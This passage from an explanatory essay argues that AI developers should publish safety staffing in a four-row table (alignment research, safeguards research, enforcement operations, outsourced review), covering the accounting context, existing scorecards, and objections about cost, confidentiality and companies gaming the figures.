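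Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Amodei disclosed that the company had held back releases and delayed training its next model. If Mowshowitz read the prospectus correctly, it understated Anthropic's willingness to make such sacrifices. A company may have reasons to understate its safety effort to investors and overstate it to everyone else, and a table with fixed definitions would make it harder to do both.

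### Where the money goes

If a company doesn't publish safety staff numbers, its accounts usually won't show what it spends on safety either. US technology companies usually sort their costs into the cost of providing the product, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. Alignment researchers would normally come under research and development, alongside the far larger number of people who make models more capable. Enforcement staff could come under the cost of providing the product, because they keep it running, or under administration with the lawyers. Contractors' fees could go in either category. Facebook spread the cost over several lines in this way when it doubled its safety and security workforce.

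A new US accounting standard will help only slightly. For financial years that begin after mid-December 2026, it requires listed companies to disclose how much of each cost line is employees' pay, but not what those employees do.

Roblox has gone further by including a line called "infrastructure and trust & safety" in its income statement. The line came to about $878 million in 2023, or nearly a third of revenue. Few companies list trust and safety in their main accounts, and investors can ask about the line. But it also includes data centres, so the total would stay the same if Roblox spent $50 million more on servers and $50 million less on moderators.

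The same line would be useless at Anthropic because computing would far outweigh everything else in it. The company expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried. A thousand reviewers at $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about as much as one day of those payments, so hiring or dismissing all of them would not visibly change the line. AI developers would have to report trust-and-safety spending separately for the figure to be useful.

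### What outside scorecards measure

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety, and they could ask for the numbers that laws don't require. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In its 2025 editions, experts graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. The published indicators don't appear to include a safety headcount, or a definition of safety staff that others could use. Technical safety research is graded on what companies publish, so the work of account reviewers doesn't count towards that grade.

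Researchers at Stanford and other universities came closer with the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023. They checked whether developers disclosed 100 kinds of information. Several concerned the workers who label training data, including who employs them, where they live and what they earn. Others concerned enforcement, such as whether a developer explains how it enforces its usage policy and whether users can appeal. But the index didn't cover who does the enforcing, so a developer could have scored full marks on both subjects without disclosing how many reviewers it had.

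Adding a question to a scorecard doesn't require waiting for a legislature. But a company can decline to answer, and a blank may harm it less than an embarrassing number would.

### A table that a company could publish

A developer could give most readers what they need in a four-row table. The figures below are for a hypothetical developer with 5,000 employees. Each person is counted by how they divide their working time, using the rules for splitting mixed jobs described earlier.

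| Type of work | FTEs | Change over a year | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 140 | +10 | Employees' research on making models behave as intended and detecting when they don't |
| Safeguards research | 90 | +30 | Employees' research on defences against harmful users |
| Enforcement operations | 260 | +80 | Employees' work on setting rules for users, running the defences and investigating cases |
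| Outsourced review | 600 | +350 | Contractors' work reviewing content, accounts and appeals |

A company that wanted a large number could add these up and announce that its safety workforce had grown by 76%, from 620 to 1,090. The table would show that 350 of the 470 additional people were contractors and that ten were doing alignment research. Readers could also choose which rows to count in their own total. If the company split the last two rows by kind of violation, a parent could see how much of that time goes to child safety.

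People who test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, or watch the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour don't fit the other rows, and would need rows of their own if there are many of them. Putting them in whichever row looks too small would defeat the purpose of having separate rows. Companies should count time spent on work that addresses both misuse and misalignment in only one row, and note how much of it there is.

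The company should also give the date of the count, the size of its whole workforce and the previous year's figures. If it changes a definition, it should recalculate the previous year's figures to match, as companies do when they change how they report their business segments. Otherwise readers could mistake the change of definition for new hiring.

An obvious place for Anthropic to publish this is the report it owes as a public benefit corporation. Chakravorti explains that Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe effort instead of results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement".

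His complaint also applies to the table, because a headcount measures effort. Chakravorti wants companies to disclose who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A developer could partly meet that demand by publishing results next to the staff numbers, such as the share of bans that a person reviewed, the usual wait for an appeal, and how often management rejected a safety team's recommendation. That last figure would have been informative about OpenAI in June 2025, if British Columbia's allegations are right.

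### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Cost is the weakest objection for a large company. If managers spent half an hour, twice a year, estimating how each of 490 employees divided their time, the work would take 490 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. Contractors already send invoices, which could help with estimates of their work. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A twelve-person startup might reasonably object, but a rule could exempt it, much as California limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

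Confidentiality deserves more weight. Anyone who wanted to post abuse in Dutch could learn from X's report that the company had listed only one moderator for the language. A developer that disclosed it had two people working to prevent biological misuse could help an attacker and perhaps put those two people at risk. Reporting staff numbers in four broad rows would reveal much less, and rounding to the nearest ten would hide the smallest changes. The DSA already lets platforms remove sensitive details from the public version of a report as long as regulators get the full one.

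Rivals might also learn about a company's priorities, but they can already learn a good deal from its job advertisements. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", but customers can't compare companies on figures that the companies keep secret.

Lawyers may worry more than engineers do about disclosing staffing figures. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A victim's lawyer would quote a table showing that enforcement staff had fallen while the number of users doubled. The public benefits when such figures can be used in court, but the legal risk may lead companies to publish nothing unless the law requires it.

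The hardest problem is that developers may game a number once it is published. A developer criticised for having few reviewers could improve its figure by hiring several hundred low-paid ones through a contractor and giving them a few minutes per case. Another developer might build a classifier that halves the number of reviewers needed, and its figure would get worse. Regulators should therefore be wary of setting a minimum number of staff, and readers should treat a fall in the last two rows as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of neglect.

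Companies could also relabel people, but they can already do that with a single total, where they are less likely to be caught. An auditor could check the total hours against payroll and contractors' invoices fairly easily. The split between safeguards research and enforcement operations would be much harder to check, so that part of the table would be the least reliable.
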